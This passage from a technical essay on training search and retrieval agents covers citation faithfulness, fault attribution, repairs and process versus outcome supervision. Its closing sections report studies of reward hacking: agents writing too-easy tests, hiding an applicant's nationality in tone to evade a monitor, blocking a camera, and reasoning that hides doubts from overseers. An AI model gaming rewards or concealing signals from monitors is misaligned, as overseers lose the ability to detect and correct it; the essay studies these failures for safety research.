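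| Version of the question | Average length in words | Average number of times each word appears |
|---|---|---|
| Clue with common words removed | 9.6 | 1.03 |
| Rewrite before reinforcement learning | 6.3 | 1.01 |
| Rewrite after reinforcement learning | 11.9 | 1.2 |

After training, 99.8% of the rewrites began with "What is name", compared with nine rewrites before. Buck and colleagues suspect this is because nearly all the answers are names. A language model used to measure fluency scored the trained rewrites as less natural than both the earlier rewrites and the stripped-down clues.

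The repeated words resemble an old technique in keyword search. A search engine can give each word t in a query the weight

weight(t) = tf(t) · log(N / df(t))

where tf(t) is the number of times the word appears in the query, df(t) is the number of documents that contain it, and N is the total number of documents. Suppose a collection has a million documents, of which 100,000 contain "wrote" and 1,000 contain "gandhi". With logarithms to base 10, "wrote" has a weight of 1 and "gandhi" a weight of 3. Typing "gandhi" twice raises its weight to 6.

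BiDAF, a neural network, doesn't use this formula, but Buck and colleagues think repeating an informative word helped in a similar way because BiDAF mostly matched words in the question to words in the text. The rewriter also learned to prefer singular nouns and sometimes included several forms of the same word, which made a match more likely. It even changed "dense" to "densey", an invented word that BiDAF could still use because it processes words partly by their letters.

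The strange wording helped only a little. A single trained rewrite did 2% better than the original clue on the test set, while the whole system gained 11.4 points of F1, so most of the improvement must have come from trying many versions of the clue and choosing among the answers.

The rewriter was a separate module that wrote its output in words, but that output still became hard to read. This separation made the queries visible, but their wording depended on the reward.

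Recent search agents write much more normal English. Pezzuti and colleagues recorded the queries that Search-R1 and a similar agent, AutoRefine, wrote for about 200,000 questions. Spelling mistakes appeared in 5% of the agents' queries, compared with about 16% of human ones. The agents used question words such as "what" and "who" 25% to 50% less often than people did. They also repeated more words. By the team's measure, words that occur only once made up 21% to 43% of the total for agents, compared with 62% to 78% for people. But an agent often writes several queries about one question, which could explain much of the repetition. The team didn't record queries from the same models before reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show what the training changed.

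*When should I search more* (2026) provides more direct evidence that training still shapes the wording of queries. Models trained with BM25, a standard keyword search method, tended to write one query listing every relevant keyword. Models trained with other retrievers wrote different numbers of queries in different styles. So the query that works best with a retriever may not be the one a person would prefer.

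The newer queries have probably remained readable for several reasons. Modern retrievers have learned from ordinary questions and passages, so ordinary wording works well. Training often penalises the policy for moving too far from the original language model. In the experiments by Chandradevan and colleagues, better queries accounted for little of the improvement from training, so the reward may have done little to change their wording. A longer training run with a weaker penalty could change the wording more.

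### Whether the cited page produced the answer

Most tests of citations check whether the cited page supports the statement. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this kind of support correctness in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A citation is faithful only if the page also affected what the model wrote. If a model answers from memory and then looks for a page that agrees, they call the result *post-rationalisation*.

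A reader can't distinguish a faithful citation from a post-rationalised one when both point to the same correct page. Wallat and colleagues therefore changed the documents and checked what the model cited. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the AI company Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model first answered questions from Natural Questions using five retrieved documents. The team then took a short cited phrase from each answer, added it to the end of a different document and ran the model again.

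In the medical journal example, this would be like adding "1781" to the end of a page about subscription prices. The page still has no information about when the Society began, so the model should not cite it as a source for the date.

| Where the team added the phrase | Share of altered documents the model cited |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
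| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

These results suggest that the model often chose its citations by matching words. The 57% figure is the share of altered documents that the model cited, and those documents were already relevant to the question. It doesn't show that 57% of the model's ordinary citations were unfaithful, although the paper's abstract describes it that way. The experiment also covered only one model, Command R+, which wrote an answer without citations before writing the version with them. That may have encouraged it to match words afterwards.

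A more direct test is to change the fact on the cited page. If a developer changes 1781 to 1791 and the model still answers 1781, the page probably wasn't the source of the original answer. It's also possible that the model normally uses the page but rejects a date that conflicts with its memory. LOTAPO applies a similar causal test by deleting a search from a finished run.

Citations can also simply be wrong. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* mentions a Peking University benchmark on which leading models often gave the right answer about a document but cited the wrong source.

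### Searching for an answer or confirming one

An agent that searches many times can still depend heavily on what it learned in training. In *LiveBrowseComp*, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested models on BrowseComp questions without any search tools, giving each model four attempts per question. The best model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once.

The researchers then restored the search tool but removed every document that supported the correct answer, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones. All six models did worse than they had without searching. Their average score fell from 26.1% to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

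Fan and colleagues conclude that the agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses and do badly when they can't find confirmation. But the drop also shows that the search results affected the answers. If the agents had reported what they remembered and added sources afterwards, removing the evidence would have made little difference. Some of the drop may come from the instructions, because the prompt for the test without search told the models to make their best guess when uncertain.

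The researchers also traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model they examined, more than half of the queries used information that came first from the model's own reasoning rather than from a search result. This share rose above 60% in later rounds. When a search returned evidence for the correct answer, the agents used it 24.7% to 32.2% of the time, depending on the model. Evidence counted as used if it appeared in the reasoning or the final answer within the next three rounds.

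A query based on the model's own guess can still be faithful. Someone researching the medical journal might suspect that a medical society publishes it and search for that society by name. If the agent writes such a guess in its reasoning before searching, the record correctly shows where the query came from. But a user who sees only a list of sources could wrongly conclude that the agent found the answer by reading them. The measure of evidence use is also limited, because a model can use a passage without mentioning it or mention a passage that didn't affect its answer.

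Fan and colleagues wrote 335 questions to test agents on facts they were unlikely to know. Each question depended on an obscure event from the previous 90 days. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, 11 models scored 28.0% to 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. People solved about the same share of both sets, 31% and 30%, so the new questions were probably not much harder to research. Agents searched for longer on the new questions, and far fewer runs ended after only a few searches. Agents may therefore follow the evidence more closely when they can't guess the answer.

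In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) analysed 14.44 million real search requests that outside agents sent to a research search engine between June and December 2025. They reran the queries to recover the results and found that, on average, 54% of the new words in a query had appeared in earlier results.

This suggests agents often build on what they find, but a shared word doesn't prove the agent took it from a passage. A result about the Massachusetts Medical Society would probably contain the word "founded", which an agent might have used anyway. The logs contain no reasoning text, so the researchers couldn't check whether the agent had thought of a word before it appeared in the results. The two findings are compatible because Ning and colleagues counted words, while Fan and colleagues classified whole queries.

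### Whether the reasoning uses the evidence

In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) checked the written reasoning of agents trained by reinforcement learning. A language model judged whether each query followed from the reasoning before it, and whether the reasoning after each search made proper use of the results. A program checked whether the text of the final answer appeared in the last piece of reasoning. The table shows the results on HotpotQA for agents with 7 billion parameters.

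| Agent | Exact match | Queries that follow from the reasoning | Reasoning that uses the results | Answers that appear in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3% | 81.7% | 56.4% | 77.4% |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 80.8% | 58.6% | 91.2% |
| DeSA | 42.4% | 25.6% | 16.0% | 48.5% |

The three agents were about equally accurate, but they differed greatly in how well their reasoning explained their answers. DeSA did worst on this measure, even though its training directly rewards successful searches. A developer therefore can't judge whether an agent's reasoning explains its answer by looking at its accuracy or the quality of its searches.

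These scores measure whether the text is consistent, which doesn't show that one step caused the next. A model could write a consistent explanation for an answer it had already reached. A low score doesn't prove unfaithfulness either, because the model may have used a passage without mentioning it.

Small changes to the reward can make the reasoning much less informative. One version of Search-R1 was also rewarded for correct formatting. Its average exact match over seven test sets was almost the same as the ordinary version's (43.6% compared with 43.1%), but the share of reasoning that used the search results fell from 60.8% to 36.3%, and the share of answers that appeared in the reasoning fell from 80.8% to 15.0%. Zhou and colleagues found that this agent often read a set of results and issued the next query without discussing what it had found. It tended to keep searching until it reached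 the search limit and had to answer.

They then trained an agent with a small extra reward for reasoning that used the results. This raised the share from 60.8% to 69.7% and exact match from 43.1% to 44.7%. The gain in faithfulness is hard to interpret because the same model supplied the reward and measured faithfulness, so the agent may partly have learned to write what that model scores highly. When the extra reward applied from the start of training, the share rose to 76.6%, but exact match was only 43.3%.

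### How a reward for the answer can change the reasoning

A reward that scores only the answer can also change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Drori and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*.

Suppose, for example, that a company wants its assistant to sound confident, so it gives a correct answer a reward of 1, or 0.5 if the answer contains a hedge such as "probably". The policy answers the question about the medical journal's publisher ten times and gives the correct date each time. In five of the attempts, the reasoning includes a doubt about whether the page describes the right society, and four of those answers contain a hedge. In the other five, the reasoning includes no doubt, and only one answer contains a hedge.

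Five answers therefore earn 1 and five earn 0.5. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so GRPO gives the confident answers an advantage of +1 and the hedged ones −1. The reasoning in each attempt gets the same advantage as the answer. For the five attempts that mention a doubt, the average is

(1 − 4) / 5 = −0.6

and for the five that don't, it is +0.6. Training makes the policy less likely to write down its doubts, although the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning text. The doubts may still be justified, but a person reading the record would no longer learn about them.

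Training only on the answer's tokens would not fully solve the problem, because it changes weights that also produce the reasoning. A habit of avoiding hedges in answers could therefore spread to the reasoning. The concern also applies to commercial models. In September 2026, OpenAI reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, meaning that its reasoning gave observers less information about its behaviour.

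One remedy is to use separate models for the reasoning and the answer, so that training the answer model to sound confident doesn't change the reasoning model's weights. The reasoning model also needs its own reward, such as one that depends only on whether the answer is correct. If it received the full reward, expressing doubt in its reasoning could still lower its score by leading the answer model to hedge.

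This remedy requires separate weights, so giving one model several roles isn't enough. The three parts of MMOA-RAG share one set of weights, so training one part can change how the others write. Separate weights and rewards also don't guarantee readable reasoning. Google's rewriter had its own weights and a reward based only on the quality of the answers, and it still learned to write "peace peace".

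### What each design lets a person inspect

When separate modules select passages and generate the answer, a developer can tell which retrieved passages the generator didn't receive. In MMOA-RAG, these are the passages the selector rejected. Search-R1 uses a single policy, and every retrieved passage stays in its input, so any of them could have affected the answer.

The visible interface between modules limits the information each module receives from the others, but doesn't show how the module uses it. SeeKeR shows which sentence its knowledge pass copied, but not why it copied that one rather than another. An embedding-based retriever's scores are no easier to interpret than its vectors. A generator can also answer from its weights without using the retrieved passages.

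A single policy also leaves a detailed record if it searches and the developer can see the log. *SearchAtlas* (2026) describes how to turn such a record into a graph. A program extracts the queries, search results and page visits, and a language model then identifies which earlier evidence supports each later query and each fact in the answer. The researchers applied the method to 1,350 trajectories from five agent configurations.

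The graph can show that an agent took a fact from memory without checking it, or that it researched one of the question's requirements but never used the results. For example, an agent might search for the publisher of the medical journal, abandon that search, and answer with the founding date of a different society. But the graph's links are a language model's judgement of which evidence supports which step. To find out whether a passage changed the answer, a developer would have to remove the passage and run the agent again.

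## Finding the faulty stage and repairing it

A developer can also find out which stage caused a wrong answer by changing one thing and running the system again. The developer then has to fix that stage and check that the fix hasn't broken answers that used to be right. A design can make one of these tasks easy and another hard. For example, a developer may be able to see in a log exactly which sentence a generator misread, but have no quick way to stop it from misreading others.

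### Replacing one stage at a time

Suppose a search system answers 60 of 100 test questions correctly. A developer writes a good query by hand for every question and leaves the rest of the system alone, and the score rises to 68. The developer then skips the search and gives the generator the correct passages, and the score rises to 85. If no correct answer turned wrong along the way, the 40 failures divide into

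query: 68 − 60 = 8

retriever: 85 − 68 = 17

generator: 100 − 85 = 15

The retriever is the best part to work on by this count, but the count depends on the order of the substitutions. Suppose the developer had first replaced the retriever with a librarian, who found the best passages for the system's own queries, and the score had risen to 72. Supplying the correct passages would then add another 13. The developer would now attribute 13 failures to the query writer and only 12 to the retriever.

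The order matters because some questions have more than one fault. These numbers fit both results:

| What would fix the question | Questions |
|---|---|
| A better query, but not a better retriever | 5 |
| A better retriever, but not a better query | 9 |
| Either one | 3 |
| Only both together | 8 |

The part that the developer replaces first gets the blame for the 3 questions that either change would fix, and the other part gets the blame for the 8 that need both. The query writer's total is therefore 5 + 3 = 8 if it is replaced first and 5 + 8 = 13 if it is replaced second. The retriever's totals in those same two cases are 9 + 8 = 17 and 9 + 3 = 12. Averaging over the two orders gives 10.5 for the query writer and 14.5 for the retriever, which are the Shapley values that Chandradevan and colleagues used to diagnose a single policy. The averages split the blame for the 11 shared questions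 evenly, but the developer has to test the combinations to learn that 8 of those questions will stay wrong until they fix both parts.

The generator may not have caused all 15 remaining failures, because a reference answer may be wrong or a question ambiguous. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) collected 100 failed runs from a test of tool use and set aside 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure.

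The same test works on a single policy, since its queries and passages are text that a program can replace during a run. But the policy's earlier reasoning stays in its input. If the policy proposed a search for the journal in that reasoning and the results are about the Massachusetts Medical Society, it may respond differently than if it had written the query itself.

### When correcting a part makes the result worse

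In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues ran a substitution test on a photo-captioning system with three separately trained parts. A detector listed the objects and activities in the photograph, using a vocabulary of 1,000 common words. A language model, which never received the photograph, turned the list into 500 possible captions. A reranker then picked the caption that best matched the photograph.

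The researchers paid crowdworkers to correct the output of each part for 1,000 photographs. They fed the corrections back into the system, let the later parts run as usual, and had crowdworkers rate the new captions.

| Corrected output | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
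| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three parts | 86.9% |

The system's designers had wrongly assumed that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker. But a better reranker can't fix every caption, because about a fifth of the photographs had no satisfactory caption among their ten best candidates.

Correcting the activities left the captions slightly worse. The drop of 0.7 points could be chance, but Nushi and colleagues give examples of corrections that made captions worse. The language model couldn't always build a sensible sentence around a corrected verb, and produced phrases such as "A woman holding an office". In another case, the detector had listed a computer in a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, and removing it from the list made the caption worse. The language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses, so it wrote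 about a person instead.

Over the whole set, these interactions nearly cancelled out. The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, and correcting everything at once gained 29.1. A developer could therefore have used the separate tests to decide what to work on, though the tests would not always have predicted the results for individual captions.

The full set of corrections and ratings cost $1,850, far less than building three better components to see which one helps. However, the test only works where people can read and correct what passes between the components. People can't correct a query vector the way they can rewrite a search query, so for an embedding-based retriever the developer has to replace the passages it returns. The test also simulates nearly perfect repairs, so a real new reranker would deliver only part of the gain.

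*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes the underlying problem and calls it "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model learns to allow for consistent errors in its inputs, such as a value that is always too high. If another team corrects that value without announcing the change, the model keeps making the allowance and its predictions get worse.

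Sculley and colleagues also warn about *correction cascades*, in which each new model learns to correct the one before it. Suppose a company's retriever ranks old pages too high. Instead of fixing it, one team trains a reranker to move recent pages up, and a second team trains another model to undo this for questions about history. If someone then fixes the retriever, the reranker will push recent pages up too far. The company may end up in what they call an "improvement deadlock", where improving any one part makes the whole system worse.

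A part carries this risk if it learned from its neighbour's real output, whether the two were trained jointly or separately. For example, a generator trained on the passages that one retriever finds will get used to that retriever's mistakes. SeeKeR's response pass learned from correct knowledge, so it didn't depend on another part's errors, but it also had no practice in handling them.

One remedy is to keep a frozen copy of an input and switch to the new version only after testing it. But the frozen copy goes out of date, and someone has to maintain both versions. The paper draws on experience with live systems and doesn't measure how often such problems occur.

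### How accurately people and models locate faults

Replacing parts by hand is practical for a test set but not for every user complaint. Developers would prefer a program that reads the log of a failed run and identifies the mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this task, Who&When, with 184 failures from 127 systems. In each system, several language-model agents divide up a task. One might browse the web while another reads files. These roles resemble modules, although the agents in most of the systems run on the same model.

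Three experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. They spent 84 hours on this, almost half an hour per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels.

GPT-4o did much worse than the experts. It named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once, compared with about 21% for random guessing. It named the right step in 14.2% of cases when it read the log one step at a time, barely better than the roughly 12% expected by chance. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, its step accuracy was close to zero.

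Poor judgements of single runs can still be useful when added up. In the one system with enough failures to tally, all three ways of reading the log correctly identified the agent that failed most often. A developer deciding which module to retrain needs these totals more than a judgement of any particular run.

Part of the difficulty was that the Who&When logs contain what the agents wrote but not what they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failures with complete records. A language model that could look things up in these records found the responsible component in 65.9% of cases and the step in 30.3%. Letting the model rerun the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy to 33.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, component accuracy fell to about 54% and step accuracy to about 17%. So a developer gains more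 from logging the full input to every stage than from rerunning the system.

SWE-Agent, a coding assistant and one of the three systems Chen and colleagues studied, is a single agent whose components are functions such as planning and tool use. The model found the responsible component in 63.6% of SWE-Agent's failures, compared with about 67% for the two multi-agent systems, and it was nearly as good at finding the responsible step. Dividing the work among agents therefore hardly helped the model locate faults, though the comparison is rough because it covers only 44 SWE-Agent failures and the systems worked on different tasks.

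Newer models still miss the exact faulty step in most failures. *DeFA* (2026) tested three models on Who&When with the step-by-step method, which found the exact step in 22% to 27% of failures. The models came within three steps of it in about 60%, which may be close enough for a person to take over. *ReCast* (2026), which used models including GPT-5.6 Luna, reports 11% to 32% for the same method on Who&When and on the benchmark with complete records.

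Xu and Gao (2026) show in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that higher scores on other benchmarks can be misleading. Many newer benchmarks create failures by planting an error in a run. In 311 runs of a text-game agent, each with 30 steps and one planted error, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the error 56% to 59% of the time. A simple classifier that counted the words in each step separately found all 311 errors. It couldn't compare a step with the rest of the run, so it must have detected the planted errors by their wording.

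The classifier's advantage disappeared on mistakes that agents had made on their own. On a different benchmark with both kinds of failure, a similar classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. Xu and Gao also fine-tuned models to find the planted errors in the text game. These models scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error. Teams should therefore test an automatic fault finder on real failures from their own system.

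People can also disagree about which mistake counts as the fault. Suppose a query writer searches for the wrong society, and a selector that should have rejected the irrelevant passages keeps them. Correcting either mistake would have led to a correct answer. Who&When blames the query writer because its mistake came first. Chen and colleagues would blame the selector because its job was to catch such mistakes, and the run could still have recovered until the selector kept the passages. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) also rejects automatically blaming the earliest candidate. Its three annotators agreed closely on runs of about 29 steps (0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less on coding runs of about 120 steps (0.67).

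Reading a log can suggest which correction would have prevented a failure, but confirming this requires a new run with that correction. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes a reporting standard based on this requirement. For repair, finding a change that is easy to make and prevents the failure matters more than identifying which stage caused it.

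Even a correct diagnosis may lead to only a partial repair. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures in 1,642 runs into 14 types and then tried two repairs. Defining the agents' roles more clearly raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and adding a verification step raised it by 15.6, but many failures remained after both.

### Five repairs for one fault

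Suppose a shop's AI assistant tells customers they have 30 days to return a product. The limit has been 14 days since March, but the old policy page is still in the collection and ranks above the new one. The shop could fix this in at least five ways. The times in the table are rough estimates for a medium-sized system.

| Repair | Time | Reach | Main risk | Possible with a single policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
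| Correct or delete the old page | Minutes | Questions that retrieve this page | Customers who bought before March get the wrong rule | Yes |
| Add a rule that removes expired pages | Hours | All pages with an expiry date | Removes old pages that some questions need | Yes |
| Replace the retriever | Hours to days | Every search | Worse results for questions that already worked | Yes |
| Retrain one module, such as the generator, to compare dates | Hours to days | Every input to that module | The module gets worse at something else | No |
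| Retrain the whole policy | Days | Every trained stage | Searches, answers and refusals can all change | Yes |

Correcting the page is the obvious repair, and it works equally well for a pipeline and for an agent trained end to end, because the documents are outside the model in both. It helps only if the wrong answer came from the page. If the generator learned "30 days" in training, it may keep producing that answer after the page is corrected. Correcting one page also doesn't prevent errors from the next outdated one.

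A rule covers more cases but is crude. When SeeKeR's developers added the current month to every query, fewer completions were false, but fewer made sense too. Rules also can't stop what the model generates from its own weights, which is partly why Zhan and colleagues got much less benefit from blocking unsafe queries than from retraining the policy with a safety reward. Retraining is slow, but it can be the only repair that works when a fault is spread across the model's behaviour.

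Replacing a retriever can bring a large improvement, as it did for MMOA-RAG, even without retraining the other parts. If the new retriever uses embeddings, the developer has to build a new index.

The clearest advantage of separate weights is that a developer can retrain one module without changing the others. This is often quick. In the Capital One experiments, tuning the retriever alone took a small fraction of the time of joint tuning. A developer can't isolate a repair this way in a single policy, because the same weights produce both the queries and the answers. Even training applied only to the words of the queries can also change the answers. A possible compromise is to put a separate query rewriter between the policy and the search tool, which can then be retrained alone.

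A single policy can combine quick repairs with retraining. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent for food delivery in which the Chinese company Meituan replaced GPT-5.4 with its own 31-billion-parameter model. The model receives the current operating procedures as part of its input, so staff can change a refund rule without retraining it. To teach the model to follow whichever version of the procedures it receives, Meituan included failures from several versions in its training, each judged by the rules in force at the time.

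When an inspection confirms a failure, an outside language model classifies the cause as the agent, a procedure, a tool or the surrounding software. Staff repair procedures, tools and software directly. If the agent was at fault, the system cuts the conversation off at the agent's first wrong decision and replaces that decision with a better one.

The agent's performance depended heavily on how it was trained on these repairs. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a small batch of them collapsed. After preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response over another, the agent handed customers straight to a human and passed only 15.1% of simulated cases. It passed 94.1% when trained with a method like the one in Search-E1, except that the hint given to the copy of the model is the diagnosis and the repair.

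Over five rounds of such updates, the share of inspected conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%; the share for GPT-5.4 was 4.60%. Retraining a whole policy therefore doesn't have to damage the rest of its behaviour, but a careless method can ruin a working agent. The study didn't include a modular system, so it can't show which design is easier to maintain.

### Checking that nothing else broke

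The overall score is a poor guide to a repair's side effects. If a repair raises the number of correct answers from 60 to 65, it may have corrected 5 answers and broken none, or corrected 12 and broken 7. Comparing the old and new answers to each question shows which happened.

Rare damage takes a large test to detect. If a repair breaks 1% of the answers that used to be right, the chance that a test of n such questions includes none of them is

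0.99ⁿ

That is about 37% for 100 questions and 5% for 300. A repair that affects a rare but serious type of request, such as a medical emergency, needs test questions of that type.

Separate modules can reduce the checking needed after a repair. Suppose a developer replaces the query writer, and the later parts always give the same output for the same input. If a question's query and the other inputs to those parts stay the same, its answer will too. If the new query writer changes 20 queries in a set of 1,000, the developer has to rerun only those 20. But a retrained query writer may reword almost every query, and a new retriever may reorder almost every list of passages, so this shortcut works mainly for small changes. After retraining a policy, the developer has to test everything again, including whether it still refuses harmful requests.

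Meituan runs each new version through a simulation based on the latest procedures, then inspects the simulated conversations for failures. The new version must score at least as well as the deployed one on the simulation and inspection combined. It then serves real customers in a comparison with GPT-5.4, and a person approves the release. The test cases never come from the failures used for training.

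The first round of training shows why Meituan needs more than one measure. The trained model completed many more simulated cases than the untrained one, but the inspection found more failures in its conversations.

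## Whether supervising steps makes a system safer than rewarding results

The alignment argument for training the stages separately is about faults that go unnoticed, and so unrepaired, because the system has learned to make bad results look good. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want if they understood it.

*Outcome supervision* trains a system on its final result, and *process supervision* trains it on judgements of its individual steps. Developers can use either one whether or not the system's stages share weights. If process supervision makes systems safer, that is a reason to give each stage its own training signal, but not necessarily its own weights.

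### The argument for judging steps

Stuhlmüller and Byun set out the argument in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), written for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant. Their example of a process-supervised system closely resembles SeeKeR, but uses a separate network for each stage.

Advocates of supervising steps claim that people can often tell whether a step is sound without knowing the result. For example, a reviewer of research on iron supplements can check whether a study was a randomised trial, and whether its participants resembled the patient, before anyone knows whether the supplements will help. Training on such judgements doesn't reward a system for distorting a measure of the final result, so the system is less likely to learn how. Because each step had to make sense to a judge, the system's abilities should also stay within what people can check.

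Supervising steps could also help with tasks that have no usable outcome. Nobody can reward a 30-year forecast for being right until 30 years have passed, but a person can judge its reasoning today.

Stuhlmüller and Byun warn that dividing a system into named parts is not enough. MuZero, a game-playing system, has three networks that learn together from the results. One of them looks like a model of how the game develops, but nothing in this training makes it represent the game in a way a person could understand.

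Eric Drexler had proposed a different kind of division in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that people could get the benefits of very capable AI from a collection of services, each with a bounded task and limited time and resources, instead of from one agent with long-term goals. A translation service needs broad knowledge but no long-term goals, because its job ends when it returns the translation. Safety would come from limiting what each service does, so nobody would have to judge the steps inside it. As Ought points out, the services have clear roles but can each still learn from results.

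### How well people can judge steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports an early DeepMind experiment that tested process supervision on grade-school mathematics. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter language model in several ways. One version imitated full solutions written by people. Another started from five worked examples, generated its own solutions and learned from those that reached the right answer, regardless of the steps they took.

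At test time, each version wrote 96 solutions to every problem. It then chose one by majority vote or with the help of a reward model, which here predicts whether a solution is correct. Some reward models learned from final answers, and others from people's labels for each step. The table's last column gives the share of correct answers whose reasoning had at least one mistake.

| What the model learned from | How it chose a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
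|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own correct answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Its own correct answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

A model that learned from final answers gave almost as many correct answers as one that learned from human solutions, and it needed only a few tokens of human labelling per question instead of hundreds. But its reasoning contained more mistakes. For example, when asked how many face masks a man uses in two days, it wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still reached the correct answer, 12.

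The reward models trained on final answers agreed more often with people's labels for the steps (85% of the time) than with the final-answer labels they had learned from (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the models than working out the answer. Faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5% when the model that had started from five examples learned from such a reward model's scores instead of directly from correct answers.

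In mathematics, then, a signal based on outcomes can come close to process supervision. The researchers warn that this may not hold elsewhere, because a wrong step in a calculation rarely leads to the right answer. In search, a system often reaches the right answer by luck.

The experiment also shows that reasoning steps are hard to judge. Although the annotators had a reference solution, the team discarded about a fifth of the training labels because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous. For the model in the first row of the table, the rate of faulty reasoning was 4.8% if both raters had to find a mistake and 18.0% if one was enough, so small differences in the last column mean little.

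A search query has no reference solution to judge it against, and a good query may look odd, like MMOA-RAG's query about an unnamed conference. The judge is often an AI rather than a person. OpenAI says that an AI usually evaluates the model's actions when it encourages aligned behaviour during goal-oriented reinforcement learning. People then have to trust the evaluator as well as the model.

### Why step rewards can still teach a trick

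Even perfect judgements of the steps don't remove the incentive to game the result if training adds up the rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy chooses step i to maximise

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where rᵢ is the reward for that step and γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. An early step can therefore earn credit for making a later reward easier to get.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove this credit. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training considers only the step itself, and maximises

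rᵢ + aᵢ

where aᵢ is the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later. The overseer makes this forecast without observing what the step leads to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer in advance.

For example, an agent might choose the pages that a grader will use to check its answer, then write the answer. Suppose the overseer prefers a varied set of pages, but it is easier to write an answer that agrees with a single short page. The score for the pages in the table includes the overseer's forecast.

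| Choice of pages | Score for the pages | Score for the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five varied pages | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| One short page | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning with γ = 1 favours the short page because its total reward is higher. MONA compares only 0.8 with 0.7 when it trains the choice of pages, so it favours the varied set. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the trick for this to work. If both choices had scored 0.8, MONA would have neither encouraged nor discouraged the trick.

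### MONA's experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA against ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, with the same rewards for both. Two of the settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, and had two steps each.

In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct tests that were too easy. If the task is to recognise isosceles triangles, every test can use an isosceles triangle, and a program that always answers "true" will pass. The ordinarily trained agent earned more reward, but the MONA agent wrote better code according to separate, high-quality tests. But the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, to leave room for improvement,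 so the difference may not be the same size in normal use.

In the loan task, the agent rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. Changing only the nationality in the application made this agent's decisions much less accurate, which showed that it was using the hidden signal. The MONA agent's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

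The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training, so the monitor may not have caused the agent to hide the signal. In one run, they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still encoded nationality in its tone.

The remaining setting was a simple grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. The MONA agent didn't learn this.

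These results qualify the case for process supervision, because the ordinary agents learned to game the result even though both kinds of agent received rewards for their steps. Most of the search agents with step credit described earlier also receive a reward for the final answer, so they still have an incentive to game it.

In another experiment relevant to modular systems, the researchers trained the part of the loan system that rewrites applications, and based the approval it received on the decisions of a separate model with fixed weights. The agent again learned to signal nationality through its tone, because this influenced the fixed model. The s3 system has the same structure, since its searcher learns from the answers of a fixed generator. Nobody has shown that s3 learned to influence its generator this way, but keeping the parts separate would not prevent it. The local rewards in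 Optimas also depend on final results. To provide MONA's protection, the overseer has to judge whether a query or a set of passages looks useful, without rewarding it for what the generator then does.

### What MONA gives up

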